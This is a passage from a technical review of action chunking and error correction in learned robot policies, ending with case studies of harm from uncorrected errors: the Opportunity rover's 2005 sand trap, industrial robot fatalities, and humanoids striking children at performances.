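Chunks helped on Tool Hang even though the demonstrator had no memory, so missing memory can't be the whole explanation. The amount of training data may explain much of the conflict. Zeng and colleagues repeated the table-leg experiment with 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 scripted demonstrations. When the script had no memory, the best execution horizon was four actions with 100 demonstrations, but the preference for chunks disappeared with 200 or more. Zhang and colleagues used 50 and 100, so both experiments suggest that compounding error matters when data are scarce. When the script had memory, the best policies used chunks even with 1,000 demonstrations.

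Zeng and colleagues also tested compounding error directly with HG-DAgger, in which a person decides where a run went wrong. They started with policies trained on 200 demonstrations and collected 50 failures at each of five execution horizons. One person marked when each run first went wrong, and the script took over from there. They added 40 successful corrections to the data for each horizon, retrained the policies and repeated the process twice, marking 1,500 failures in total.

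If compounding error were the main reason for chunks, the corrections should have helped most at short horizons. The best horizon didn't noticeably change for the script with memory, while results for the memoryless script shifted slightly towards shorter horizons.

The test is less decisive than it looks, because with 200 memoryless demonstrations the best horizon was already one action and could not get any shorter. The script with memory also supplied the corrections for the policies trained to imitate it, so those corrections contained the same hidden waits and alignment habits as the original data. The corrections fixed basic errors such as missed insertions, but the robots continued to hover and repeat themselves.

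Zeng and colleagues suggest that demonstrator quality could also explain the Tool Hang result. The demonstrator succeeded in only about 70% of its runs, and Zhang and colleagues kept only the successes, which Zeng and colleagues think could have made the remaining data look as if they came from a demonstrator with memory. But if a demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, it still does so in the successful runs. As long as the recorded state is complete, selection changes which states appear in the data without making the actions depend on the past. Keeping only successes could remove examples of difficult states, which would make compounding error worse.

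The two studies also differ in their tasks and inputs. Zhang and colleagues gave their policies exact positions, while Zeng and colleagues used camera images, and neither group ran the other's task. Training on several hundred memoryless Tool Hang demonstrations would be a direct test. If the benefit of chunks disappeared, the original result would mostly reflect scarce data. If it remained, compounding error would matter on Tool Hang even with plenty of data.

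The two groups disagree mainly about how much each mechanism matters. Zhang and colleagues accept that chunks can prevent stalling when demonstrations contain pauses, and Zeng and colleagues accept that compounding error plays a part.

### A longer memory instead of longer chunks

If chunks make up for missing memory, a policy with more memory should need them less. Zeng and colleagues trained policies for a table-leg task on 200 human demonstrations, with contexts of 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 frames. The best execution horizon was six actions with 2 frames of context and one or two actions with 16 or 20.

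They then used the script with memory and increased the data from 200 to 1,000 demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations, policies with long contexts still did poorly if they executed fewer than four actions per look. With 1,000, the best policies used 12 to 20 frames, executed fewer than four actions per look and succeeded in 93.2% of runs. The best policy with 2 frames executed six actions per look and succeeded in 90.6% of runs.

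That difference of 2.6 points is too small to be statistically significant. With 500 runs behind each rate, the gap would have to be about 3.4 points, even before accounting for both figures being the best of many settings. The result is better evidence that a policy with enough memory and data can look often without losing performance than that looking often improves performance.

Zeng and colleagues also tried two tasks on physical robots with two arms. In one, the robot had to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle, and in the other it had to slide a paper slip into a barely larger plastic bag without creasing it. The policies trained on 516 and 540 human demonstrations and predicted ten actions a second. Each success rate comes from 20 trials:

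| Frames of context | Actions per look | One pill | Paper slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 4 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 4 | 80% | 70% |
| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |
| 12 | 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 12 | 4 | 70% | 65% |
| 12 | 8 | 60% | 65% |

Twenty trials per cell are too few to compare most pairs of cells, but combining the two tasks makes the pattern clearer. With 2 frames, raising the execution horizon from two actions to eight increased the successes from 22 to 31 out of 40. With 8 frames, the same change reduced them from 35 to 23. So the effect of looking more often reversed when the policy had more memory. The best setting with 8 frames had 35 successes and the best with 2 frames had 31, a difference that could easily be chance.

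More memory can also reduce a policy's success. Success at the two-action horizon fell on both physical tasks when the context grew from 8 to 12 frames. In one simulated version of the block-pushing task, longer contexts greatly reduced success overall. Each additional frame creates more combinations of images that the demonstrations may not cover. A policy can also learn misleading patterns from the history, a problem called causal confusion.

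Developers usually save copies of a network during training and often prefer late ones, but Zeng and colleagues found that policies that looked often tended to work best with earlier copies. In the pill task, using the last copy instead of an earlier one reduced success by up to 40%. A developer who tests only the last copy could therefore wrongly conclude that frequent looking doesn't work.

### Acting on an older image

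Chunking makes a robot both look less often and act on older images. Lazzati and colleagues separated these effects by testing a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an image from a fixed number of steps earlier. On Libero-90, this policy succeeded in 94.0% of runs, compared with 89.2% for chunks. At least on those tasks, chunks seem to help because their later actions come from older images, not because the robot makes fewer decisions.

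Demonstrators sometimes pause, and an image from before the pause can show more clearly what will happen next than a current image does. Across Libero-90, the network predicted the demonstrators' actions best from an image ten steps old. An older image also shows the robot before its most recent mistakes, so it is more likely to resemble the training data.

Lazzati and colleagues prove that delay can limit compounding error as much as chunks do, assuming predictable dynamics that don't amplify small differences. In the worst case, a policy that acts on the current image loses performance in proportion to 2ᴴ·ε, where H is the number of steps in the task and ε is the error in copying the demonstrator. With chunks of k actions or a delay of k steps, the loss is at most of order (k + 1)^(H/k)·ε. For H = 100 and k = 10, the factor multiplying ε falls from about 10³⁰ to about 3 × 10¹⁰. Both numbers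 are far too large to predict how a real robot performs.

A fixed delay isn't enough on every task. It did much worse than chunks on Tool Hang, so Lazzati and colleagues also tried choosing the delay at random before each action:

| Tasks | One action per look | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Square (Robomimic) | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
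| Tool Hang (Robomimic) | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

One explanation is that a chunked policy works like an ensemble, a group of models whose individual errors partly cancel out. During training, the network learns to predict the same action from the current image, the previous image, and earlier ones. Executing a chunk uses each of these relationships in turn, while a policy with a fixed delay uses only one.

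The errors don't seem to cancel within a single action. When Lazzati and colleagues averaged the available predictions at every step, success on Tool Hang was 42.2%, lower than with a fixed delay. They suggest that the errors average out over successive movements, which would explain why random delays work better, but the experiments don't show this directly.

An experiment on a physical arm compared the methods on three tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task and 50 runs per method. Random delays performed as well as or better than action chunks. Fixed delays performed better than one action per look but generally worse than chunks.

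These results partly conflict with those of Zeng and colleagues. Across the 90 Libero tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how much memory the demonstrators seemed to use and how much chunks improved success. They measured memory by how much better the network predicted actions from an older image than from the current one, averaged over whole demonstrations. One short pause barely changes that average, even if the task's success depends on it. In the drawer task, for example, predictions from the two images were about equally accurate except around the pause. The weak correlation is therefore limited evidence against the memory explanation.

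Lazzati and colleagues also doubt that longer histories are the solution, and write that policies with long histories usually perform very poorly. They used 50 demonstrations per task, while Zeng and colleagues generally used at least 200 and found that policies with long contexts improved as the data increased. With few demonstrations, chunks or delays may be more practical than long histories.

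Delay is a weaker substitute for chunks when control is faster. Lazzati and colleagues mostly used 15 to 20 actions a second. At 50 to 60, delayed policies could no longer match chunked ones, but they improved significantly when the researchers treated each group of five consecutive actions as one. People update their movements less than 50 times a second, so neighbouring actions in a fast recording probably belong to the same decision. ACT records and moves at 50 actions a second, which is in the range where a delay alone was not enough.

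## What happens to an error inside an action sequence

Action chunks can help a policy imitate its demonstrators, but a robot executing a chunk doesn't respond to a mistake until the chunk ends. This does little harm if small errors die out by themselves, as Zhang and colleagues assume in their theorem. Goyal measured how often errors die out in twelve simulated manipulation tasks by slightly disturbing a single action and tracking how far the robot strayed from its undisturbed path.

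### Disturbing one action

The tasks came from three benchmark families, robomimic, MimicGen and RoboCasa, and ranged from lifting an object to precise insertion and opening kitchen drawers. The test has the same steps at every starting state:

1. The simulator runs the next actions and records the robot's path.
2. It returns to the starting state and adds a random offset to the first movement command. The typical offset matches the policy's usual prediction error, so the disturbance resembles a mistake the policy might really make.
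3. In the open-loop version, the simulator replays the remaining actions unchanged. In the closed-loop version, the policy replans after every step.
4. After each step j, the simulator measures the distance dⱼ between the disturbed and undisturbed runs.

In the closed-loop version, the policy controls both runs and uses the same random numbers in each, so any difference between them comes from the disturbance. Goyal repeated each test with eight disturbances and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the distance:

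log dⱼ ≈ α + λj.

Each step multiplies the error by e^λ, which plays the same role as a in the drift equation, so the error grows if λ is positive and shrinks if λ is negative. Goyal counted an error as growing only if the distance at least doubled over the measured window according to the fitted line, and as shrinking only if it at least halved. In both cases, the slope also had to differ clearly from zero. All other states went into a middle group, where the error changed too little or too irregularly to count as either.

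### Most of the growth comes early

These are the open-loop results. Each range covers the tasks in a family and several ways of choosing the starting states:

| Benchmark family | Error grew over 24 steps | Error shrank over 24 steps | Error grew over 8 steps | Error shrank over 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robomimic | 15–31% | 0–3% | 60–72% | 0–2% |
| MimicGen | 18–30% | 0–6% | 40–75% | 0–7% |
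| RoboCasa | 3–14% | 0–5% | 74–85% | 0–4% |

Shrinking errors were rare in both windows. The share of growing errors depends heavily on the window, because the two runs usually separate quickly in the first few steps and then stay about the same distance apart. For example, an error that grows from 1 mm to 2.2 mm in eight steps and then stays there counts as growing in the 8-step window, because it more than doubles. Over 24 steps, the flat part reduces the fitted line's growth to less than a doubling, so the same error falls into the middle group. The robot is still 2.2 mm off its path, so a state in the middle group isn't necessarily safe.

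A chunk of eight actions may therefore end while the error is still growing. Goyal suggests that a series of short chunks could repeatedly expose the robot to this early growth, but a test with one disturbance can't show whether errors from successive chunks add up. Some of the early growth may also occur simply because an arm needs time to carry out a changed command, so the two runs can keep separating for several steps even if the error isn't causing further error.

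### Replanning stops growth more often than it reverses it

Replanning after every step rarely brought the robot back to its path. In the closed-loop tests, the error clearly shrank in only 3 to 88 states per task, against hundreds where it didn't. In all three families, there were almost no states where the error grew under open-loop execution but shrank under replanning. Such states would give the clearest reason to shorten the execution horizon. More often, an error that grew under open-loop execution neither clearly grew nor clearly shrank under replanning, and in other states it kept growing.

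Stopping an error from growing is useful, but the error remains and new ones can add to it, as with a = 1 in the drift equation. A lasting difference between two runs doesn't always matter, though, since a robot can grasp a cup from slightly different positions. Goyal measured distances and not task success, so the results don't show which execution horizon is best.

All the tests took place in simulation, with one small disturbance to a movement command and no slipping objects. Two tasks had no trained policy, so the closed-loop results cover ten tasks. Goyal trained the policies for individual tasks on expert demonstrations without added disturbances, so their training included few examples of how to recover.

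### Execution horizons that adapt

Goyal also trained a network to predict open-loop error growth from camera images and joint readings. Given one state where the error grew and one where it shrank, the network ranked them correctly 63–94% of the time, depending on the task. A robot could use such predictions to look more often where errors tend to grow. Most methods that adapt the horizon rely on the policy's confidence instead.

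In *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the policy predict 20 candidate chunks from the same image. An action's entropy measures how widely the predictions for it spread, so it is low when the candidates largely agree. The software averages the entropy over the first h actions and ends the chunk where including one more action would raise that average most. A lower limit on movement keeps chunks from becoming too short. In one task, the robot executed long chunks while carrying a bowl and short ones while grasping it.

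The extra candidates increased computing time from 83 to 106 milliseconds. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, the method succeeded in 62.0% of runs, compared with 59.7% for the default horizon of 16 actions and 61.2% for a fixed horizon of 8. On three physical tasks with 20 trials each, success rose from 67% to 82%. The physical tests compared the method only with the default horizon, so a better fixed horizon might have produced some of the same gain.

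The software sets the horizon before the chunk starts, so if the candidates agree and the cup then slips on the third action, the robot still carries out the rest of a long chunk. Other confidence signals have the same weakness. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) uses the policy's attention weights, which show how strongly each predicted action draws on the others. *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) objects that these weights don't directly show whether the robot can physically carry out the sequence without new observations.

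Some methods try to predict consequences instead. In *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026), the robot follows a chunk only as far as the predicted results of several candidates agree. *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026) describes a method that checks whether the task could still succeed given the predicted result of the first few actions. *Continue or Replan?* (2026) treats the horizon as a series of decisions to continue or stop, which a network learns to make from task outcomes. All three methods still fix the horizon before the robot moves.

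*VLA-Corrector* (Pan, Pan et al., 2026) uses the camera images that arrive during a chunk. A small network predicts how each action should change the image, and the software compares this with the actual change. If the mismatch stays unusually large for several steps, the robot drops its remaining actions and the policy replans. Plain replanning often leaves the robot stuck, which fits Goyal's finding that replanning rarely shrinks an error, so the software also steers the new chunk to compensate for the drift. In one simulated benchmark, cutting chunks short raised success from 48.7% to 60.4%, and also steering the new ones raised it to 64.4%.

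On a physical arm, the monitor helped most when the experimenters moved objects during the run, raising success from 40% to 68%, with 60 trials per method. In a separate simulated test, it added about 2 milliseconds of computing per step. Shortening the fixed horizon from 50 actions to 30 took roughly the same computing time and gave 69.4% success, compared with 73.1% with the monitor. The monitor can still respond late because it triggers only after several mismatches in a row. Its threshold also follows the recent level of mismatch, so a slow drift might never exceed it.

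### Computing the next chunk while the robot moves

A robot that waits for the policy to compute each new chunk stands still between chunks, and a shorter execution horizon makes it wait more often. In asynchronous execution, the policy computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. But the two chunks may follow different plans. If the old chunk takes the gripper over an obstacle and the new one takes it under, switching halfway makes the arm jerk, and averaging the two could steer it into the obstacle.

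Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, introduced real-time chunking to prevent this. If computing a chunk takes time δ and each action lasts Δt, the delay is

d = ⌊δ/Δt⌋ actions,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The robot will carry out the next d actions of the old chunk before the new one is ready. The method therefore freezes those d actions at the start of the new chunk and has the policy fill in the rest to match, much as image software fills in a missing part of a picture. The later actions of the old chunk also influence the new one, but with decreasing weight, so the robot can still change course.

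The method needs only the latest observation and the unexecuted part of the old chunk, and it increased the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. Black and colleagues tested it on six physical tasks with two robot arms, including lighting a candle with a match. The policy was π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. With an extra delay of 100 or 200 milliseconds, the robot still worked as fast as before. A robot that paused between chunks slowed down as the delay grew. Averaging overlapping chunks made the arms oscillate until a protective stop halted them.

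Real-time chunking joins the chunks smoothly, but the robot can't respond to anything new during the frozen actions. With a delay of six actions, an execution horizon of 25 and 50 actions a second, each action is based on an image that is roughly 0.1 to 0.6 seconds old. If the cup slips during that time, the arm keeps moving smoothly towards where the cup was.

### Correcting each planned action

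A small network can correct a plan faster than a large policy can produce a new one. *Leave No Observation Behind* (Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction network that runs at every step. It receives the newest observation, the planned action, that action's position in the chunk and some of the large policy's internal features, and it outputs a correction to add to the planned action. For a simulated arm, the correction network had 32 million parameters and the policy had 450 million.

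Sendai and colleagues compared it with real-time chunking in Kinetix, a physics simulator, on twelve fast-moving tasks. These are the success rates at the shortest execution horizon they tested for each delay:

| Delay in actions | Switching to each new chunk when ready | Real-time chunking | Correction network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8% | 90.9% | 90.3% |
| 1 | 78.1% | 88.2% | 89.5% |
| 2 | 75.7% | 84.1% | 87.4% |
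| 3 | 59.3% | 74.8% | 87.4% |
| 4 | 51.2% | 62.9% | 86.5% |

Corrections made no real difference when the policy could replan at every step without delay, but they recovered most of the performance lost to longer delays. They also helped on ten simulated robot-arm tasks. When the policy executed 40 actions per observation with a delay of ten steps, corrections raised the success rate from 64.4% to 84.2%.

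The network learns from the difference between the policy's planned action and the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. This teaches it to update old plans, but the recordings contain few of the states that only the robot's own mistakes would produce. Sendai and colleagues tested the method only in simulation and leave open how well it would work in unfamiliar settings.

### Choosing among candidate chunks

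A robot can also prepare several plans and switch between them instead of correcting one. *DREAM-Chunk* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a policy with a world model, a network that predicts how the robot's situation will change after each action. The policy predicts several candidate chunks from one observation, and the world model predicts the state that each candidate should produce at every step. After each action, the robot compares its latest observation with the candidates' predictions for that moment and takes its next action from the candidate with the closest match.

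Suppose the gripper reaches a can in the centre in one candidate and ends up 5 mm to the left in another. If the gripper drifts left, the second candidate matches its position better, and the robot can switch to that candidate's next action without another call to the large policy.

Chen and colleagues tested DREAM-Chunk on a Franka arm that had to insert a can into a container, which the experimenters moved just before insertion. With five candidates, the robot succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, compared with 2 of 20 for ordinary chunks. Only part of this gain came from reacting to the moved container, because half of the 18 failures with ordinary chunks happened earlier, when the robot tried to pick up the can. With DREAM-Chunk, the robot picked up the can every time and missed the insertion seven times.

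The world model took only a few milliseconds, but predicting five candidate chunks took 635 milliseconds, compared with 195 for one, which caused visible pauses. Using 10 to 20 candidates on a remote computer reduced success to 30–40%, probably because the delay grew. On a cheaper arm with a smaller policy, success rose from 75% to 95% at moving a USB plug, from 60% to 80% at catching a rolling object, and from 35% to 45% at inserting a toy block. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so any one of these gains could be due to chance.

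The robot can choose only from the movements the policy predicts. These candidates were mostly small variations on one movement, although Chen and colleagues had expected the robot to switch to clearly different ones, such as chasing an object it had missed. If the world model is poor, its predictions drift over a long chunk, and the closest match may then be the wrong candidate.

### Grasping from a moving belt

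*Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) notes that these methods are hard to compare in one experiment because they change different parts of the robot's software. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) made a partial comparison by adapting several of them to π0.5. In the main physical task, a robot arm had to pick a red cube from a conveyor belt carrying three cubes and put it in a bowl. The belt stood still or moved at 2.5 or 5 cm per second.

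Whether the robot paused between chunks of actions made the largest difference. With ten actions per observation, policies that made the robot stop and wait for each chunk succeeded in 20% of trials on the moving belts, while methods that computed the next chunk during the movement succeeded in 60–75%. A cube on the fast belt travels 2.5 cm while the robot carries out ten actions at 20 per second, and the cube keeps moving whenever the robot pauses.

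Faster computing alone did not guarantee better results. FASTER sends the first actions before the rest of the chunk is ready. In a separate timing test, it delivered an action after about 0.1 seconds, while real-time chunking took more than 0.3 seconds, yet the two performed equally well on the belt. The best method, ABPolicy, describes movements as smooth curves and fits each new curve to the actions the robot has just carried out. Li and colleagues explain that a fresh action is of little use if the arm has to jump to follow it.

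On the fast belt, speeding up the robot from 20 to 30 actions per second also increased ABPolicy's successes from 2 to 14 out of 15, and FASTER's from 0 to 5. The robot finishes each chunk sooner at the higher rate, so the cube moves less before the robot's next observation.

Observing the scene more often helped one version of the policy but not another. A copy trained for 1,000 additional steps did best with 5 actions between observations (71%), while a copy trained for 5,000 additional steps did best with 15 (67%). The second copy began every chunk with very little movement. When it replanned early, the scene had barely changed, so it predicted the same slow start again and the robot hardly moved.

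The entropy method of Liang and colleagues never beat the best fixed horizon here, and it failed on both the stationary and the fast belt. The extra candidates doubled the time to the first action, from 0.14 to 0.29 seconds. Li and colleagues also argue that entropy is the wrong signal for moving objects. Entropy can be high because several actions are equally good, and then a new image won't help the robot choose between them. It can also be low just before an object moves away. The gains Liang and colleagues reported came mostly from scenes where objects stayed still until the robot touched them, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

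Li and colleagues used 15 to 20 trials for most physical comparisons and 45 for some, all with versions of one policy. That is enough to show the effect of pauses but not to rank methods with similar scores.

### Training on disturbed states

None of these methods gives the policy new ways to recover. Li and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour by trial and error according to whether the task succeeds, but they used it to change only the random input from which the policy generates its actions. The policy could therefore produce only movements it had already learned. In the hardest belt condition, success rose from 0 of 5 trials to 9 of 15, but results got worse in some other conditions. For one copy of the policy, changing the execution horizon helped at least as much without any training.

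Goyal recommends training the policy on disturbed states. DART, a method from 2017, does this by adding noise to the demonstrator's commands while the robot performs the task. If the noise pushes the gripper 1 cm to the left of a cup, the demonstrator steers it back, and the recording then includes a correction that ordinary demonstrations may lack. Goyal suggests disturbances in all directions, because the errors in ordinary demonstrations may cover only some directions.

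Chen and colleagues found indirect evidence that this helps. In Kinetix, they used demonstrations from software experts trained under different amounts of action noise. Extra candidate chunks improved performance more when the policy had learned from experts trained under strong noise, because its candidates were more likely to include useful corrections. Chen and colleagues noticed the same pattern with human demonstrations on physical robots, but didn't test it separately.

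Goyal did not train a policy on disturbed demonstrations, so it is unknown whether doing so would shrink the many errors that otherwise only stop growing. Repeating the closed-loop measurements on such a policy would test this. The training data would also have to include the kinds of error the robot will meet. For example, demonstrations with small pushes to the gripper can teach the robot to return to a cup on the counter, but not to pick one up from the floor.

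## How uncorrected errors turn into harm

A robot that can't pick a cup up from the floor will fail its errand, but it needn't hurt anyone. An uncorrected error is a mismatch between the plan's assumptions and the world that the robot neither detects nor repairs. It typically leads to harm in four stages:

1. One of the plan's assumptions becomes false.
2. Nothing registers the change, or whatever registers it can't alter the robot's actions.
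3. The robot goes on to actions that depend on the false assumption.
4. One of these actions is forceful or can't be undone, and it damages something or injures someone.

In the kitchen example, the plan assumes that the cup will be standing beside the kettle, but the cup slips in step 2. Lifting the kettle is still harmless, but the robot then pours water where the cup should be and causes damage. The pouring movement itself is correct, since the kettle tilts at the right angle over the planned spot. An engineer who examined only that movement would find nothing to repair, because the mistake happened two steps earlier.

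### How many actions follow the first error

Suppose a plan has n steps, each step goes wrong with probability p independently of the others, and nothing stops the robot. If runs without any error count as zero, the average number of steps the robot carries out after its first error is

n − (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p.

If a robot follows a 20-step plan without correcting errors, and each step has a 5% chance of error, it carries out an average of about 7 steps after its first mistake. This average includes the 36% of runs that contain no error. In the other 64%, the average is about 11 steps, more than half of the plan. Doubling the plan to 40 steps more than triples the average over all runs, from about 7 to 23.

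If the robot looks after every five steps and stops when it finds an error, the average number of steps it takes after an error falls from 11 to about 2.

Safety depends mainly on whether any of those steps is forceful. If the only forceful step is the fifth, at least one error precedes it in 19% of runs, and if it is the twentieth, at least one does in 62%. A robot that checks for errors after every five steps and repairs any it finds would reach the twentieth step with an uncorrected error in only 19% of runs. Finding and repairing every error just before the forceful step would reduce that to zero.

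These percentages overstate the danger, because many errors don't affect the forceful step. A robot that has left a cupboard open can still pour water safely. If only one error in ten affects the forceful step, the 62% falls to 9%.

### Failed tasks and harmful ones

Most experiments on planners and learned policies measure how often the robot completes its task, which is a poor guide to how often it would do harm. A kitchen robot that stops beside the kettle gets the same score as one that pours hot water over the counter, because both failed the task. A robot can also do harm while completing its task, for example by driving over someone's foot to deliver a cup. A robot that stops whenever something looks wrong may therefore be safer, even if it completes fewer tasks.

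Feedback in the lower layers can make an error in the plan more harmful, because the control that makes a robot arm accurate also keeps it moving towards a target that has become dangerous. If a person is in the way, the joint controller responds as it would to any other disturbance and pushes harder, unless a separate force limit stops it.

### Opportunity's spinning wheels

On 26 April 2005, the 446th sol of its mission, the Mars rover Opportunity set out on a 90 m drive across a plain of low sand ripples. JPL's *Opportunity's Sol 446 Position, with Relative Heights* reports that after nearly 40 m, the wheels began to slip in a ripple about 30 cm tall and 2.5 m wide. They kept turning long enough to have covered the rest of the distance on firm ground. The rover stopped only after a turn at the end of the planned drive, when it detected that it hadn't turned properly.

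Opportunity's wheels are 25 cm across, so the missing 50 m correspond to more than 60 rotations of each wheel. As the rover carried out its later commands, the wheels dug more than 10 cm into the sand, according to JPL's *Looking Back at 'Purgatory Dune'* (2005). If the rover had stopped when it first slipped, it would probably have lost only part of a day's drive.

In David's *A Mars Rover's Great Escape* (2005), Steve Squyres, the mission's lead scientist, calls this a "blind drive", another name for directed driving. The rover estimated its position by counting wheel rotations, so its estimate showed it still moving forward. In the terms used for the kitchen robot, its wheel rotation was closed loop and its position on Mars was open loop.

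JPL's engineers had given both rovers several kinds of protection, and Biesiadecki and colleagues describe which of them worked in a blind drive:

| Check | What it could detect | In a blind drive |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on tilt, suspension angles and motor current | A rover that leans too far, drops into a hole or strains a motor | On |
| Terrain analysis from camera images | Rocks, steps, rough ground and steep slopes ahead | Off |
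| Visual odometry | A difference between wheel rotation and real movement | Off |
| Progress check | Too little movement over several steps | Unable to detect slip without visual odometry |

The first group of checks didn't stop the drive, presumably because wheels can spin in loose sand without tilting the rover or stalling a motor. Terrain analysis probably wouldn't have helped either. Maimone, Biesiadecki and colleagues explain in *Surface Navigation and Mobility Intelligence on the Mars Exploration Rovers* that the software assessed the shape of the ground, while people had to judge whether it was weak. The drivers had relied on experience, and none of the plain's many ripples had threatened the rover before that day.

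Visual odometry could have measured the slip, but a 90 m drive using it would have taken nine hours even at top speed. The drivers therefore used it mainly on slopes, where they expected the wheels to slip.

The other rover, Spirit, was climbing hills at the time and often had visual odometry switched on. On its 454th sol, roughly two weeks before Opportunity's accident, it measured more than 90% slip and stopped by itself. By then, its wheels had sunk by nearly their own radius, and several rocks were about to fall into them. JPL already had a way to detect slip, but the drivers had switched it on only where they expected to need it.

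Engineers on Earth spent more than a week testing ways out of the sand before they let Opportunity move. *Opportunity Begins Careful Rollout* reports that on the first attempt, about two and a half wheel rotations moved the rover forward 2.8 cm. On firm ground, the same rotations would have moved it about 2 m. Freeing the rover took more than five weeks, over a third of the 90 sols NASA had planned for the mission.

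### A slip check every five metres

After the accident, Squyres said that the team would avoid long blind drives in this terrain for a while and turn many of the safety checks back on. Maxwell, a rover driver, told SpaceRef that Opportunity now stopped about every five metres to check for slip. The drivers didn't have to run visual odometry for the whole drive. If each check needs one update of nearly three minutes, the 18 checks on a 90 m drive take less than an hour.

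The rover compares the distance it has really moved with the distance its wheels should have covered:

slip = 1 − (actual distance ÷ distance implied by wheel rotation).

If the slip is above a limit set by the team, the rover cancels the rest of the drive. *Opportunity Backs Out Of Potentially Sticky Situation* (2005) describes an example from sol 603. The team had planned a 45 m drive, with 35 m driven blind and then 10 m using autonomous navigation. After the first five metres, the rover measured 44.5% slip against a limit of 40% and stopped. Its front wheels had sunk 4 to 5 cm. Two sols later, it backed out onto firm rock.

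The check may have saved the mission several weeks, but nobody knows whether Opportunity would have become stuck without it. A rover with 44.5% slip is still moving and might have crossed the soft patch. A low limit also interrupts some drives that would have gone well. Biesiadecki and colleagues had found a 40% limit too sensitive in earlier tests and raised it so that the rover stopped only when slip neared 100%.

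The rover drivers worried about missed slips as well as false alarms. A driver's diary entry, *Opportunity Sol 528 (Spirit Sol 549)* (Mars and Me, 2010), describes a meeting about a drive that used the new slip check. If the check failed, the wheels could spin for the equivalent of 20 m, about half as long as in the first accident. The project manager thought the first accident was forgivable because it had never happened before, but doubted that a second would be. The drivers argued that the check was more likely to stop the rover needlessly than to miss a real slip, and the managers approved the drive.

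Opportunity dug itself into sand again in May 2006. The Planetary Society's *Mars Exploration Rovers Update* reports that the rover ended the drive once it detected that it wasn't making progress, and that Squyres judged the situation less serious than the first. In April 2009, a slip limit stopped another drive after 94.55 m, with some wheels partly in a ripple. JPL's *Skirting an Obstacle* adds that the rover moved only about 28 cm when it began to back out the next day. The check can limit how long the wheels keep digging, but it can't keep a rover out of soft sand, because the wheels have to slip before the rover can measure the slip.

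### People inside a robot's cycle

Many industrial robots repeat the same movements inside a fenced cell, on the assumption that nobody is in the way. The robot doesn't need to detect people as long as the fence keeps them out, but the assumption becomes false when someone has to go in.

On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old employee entered a cell with three robots to adjust a sensor. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces the summary by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator for workplace safety. After the adjustment, the employee asked the operator to restart the robots to confirm that the problem was gone. The employee watched two complete cycles without incident, then entered the area around one robot during the third. The robot moved down, struck the employee's head and pushed it onto a jig, a device that holds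 parts in place. The employee died of the injury.

As far as OSHA's summary shows, the robot made the same movement as in the two previous cycles, and it was fatal this time only because an employee was standing in the robot's path. OSHA doesn't say why the employee entered the cell or whether the cell had a gate switch or another device that should have stopped the robot, so we can't tell which protection was missing or failed.

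A robot may keep working after it hits someone. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, describes the country's first robot-related death, at a car plant in 1979. An arm that fetched parts struck a worker and continued working, and nobody found the victim for another 30 minutes.

Layne identified 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim. At least 24 of the deaths occurred during maintenance. Of the 17 descriptions that specify the kind of maintenance, 12 mention clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These jobs bring people into a robot's cell, sometimes while the robot still has power.

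Accidents elsewhere follow a similar pattern. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examined 369 accidents in Korea between 2009 and 2019. Of these, 43% happened during maintenance and 46% during abnormal work while the robot was operating, such as removing an object without stopping the machine properly. In just over half of the accidents, a robot caught or crushed part of someone's body.

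Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous area, and recommend that risk assessments pay more attention to the people who work with robots. Many of these accidents can also be explained by the robot continuing to move after a person had entered. The two explanations can both be true, but they lead to different remedies. Training may make people enter less often, while a sensor that stops the robot can protect those who enter anyway.

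A stopped robot can still cause harm if someone restarts it under a false assumption. According to SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, sensors at the entrance stopped a robot in December 2024 when an 18-year-old worker went in to clean a sensor. A coworker who didn't know anyone was inside then reset the machine from the control panel, and the worker died. The entrance sensors had detected someone going in, but to reset the machine safely, the coworker needed to know whether anyone was still inside.

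### Humanoids performing close to children

Organisers of robot dance performances sometimes let the audience stand within the robot's reach, because a fence would spoil the effect. In March 2026, a humanoid performing in China struck a child in the face with its arm. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi*, an AI-generated summary of press reports, places the incident in a shopping mall and reports that the robot failed to detect the child and continued its routine. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, an article in the Asia Business Daily, mentions what appears to be the same incident but places it at a festival in Shanxi, a neighbouring province with a similar name. Because the accounts disagree about the location, the claim that the robot failed to detect the child should also be treated with caution.

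On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the abdomen during a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Xinjiang. The robot was probably a G1 made by the Chinese company Unitree. Lim writes that the boy had leaned in close while the robot performed a spinning kick. He apparently escaped serious injury. The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* reports that his mother complained about how slowly the staff responded.

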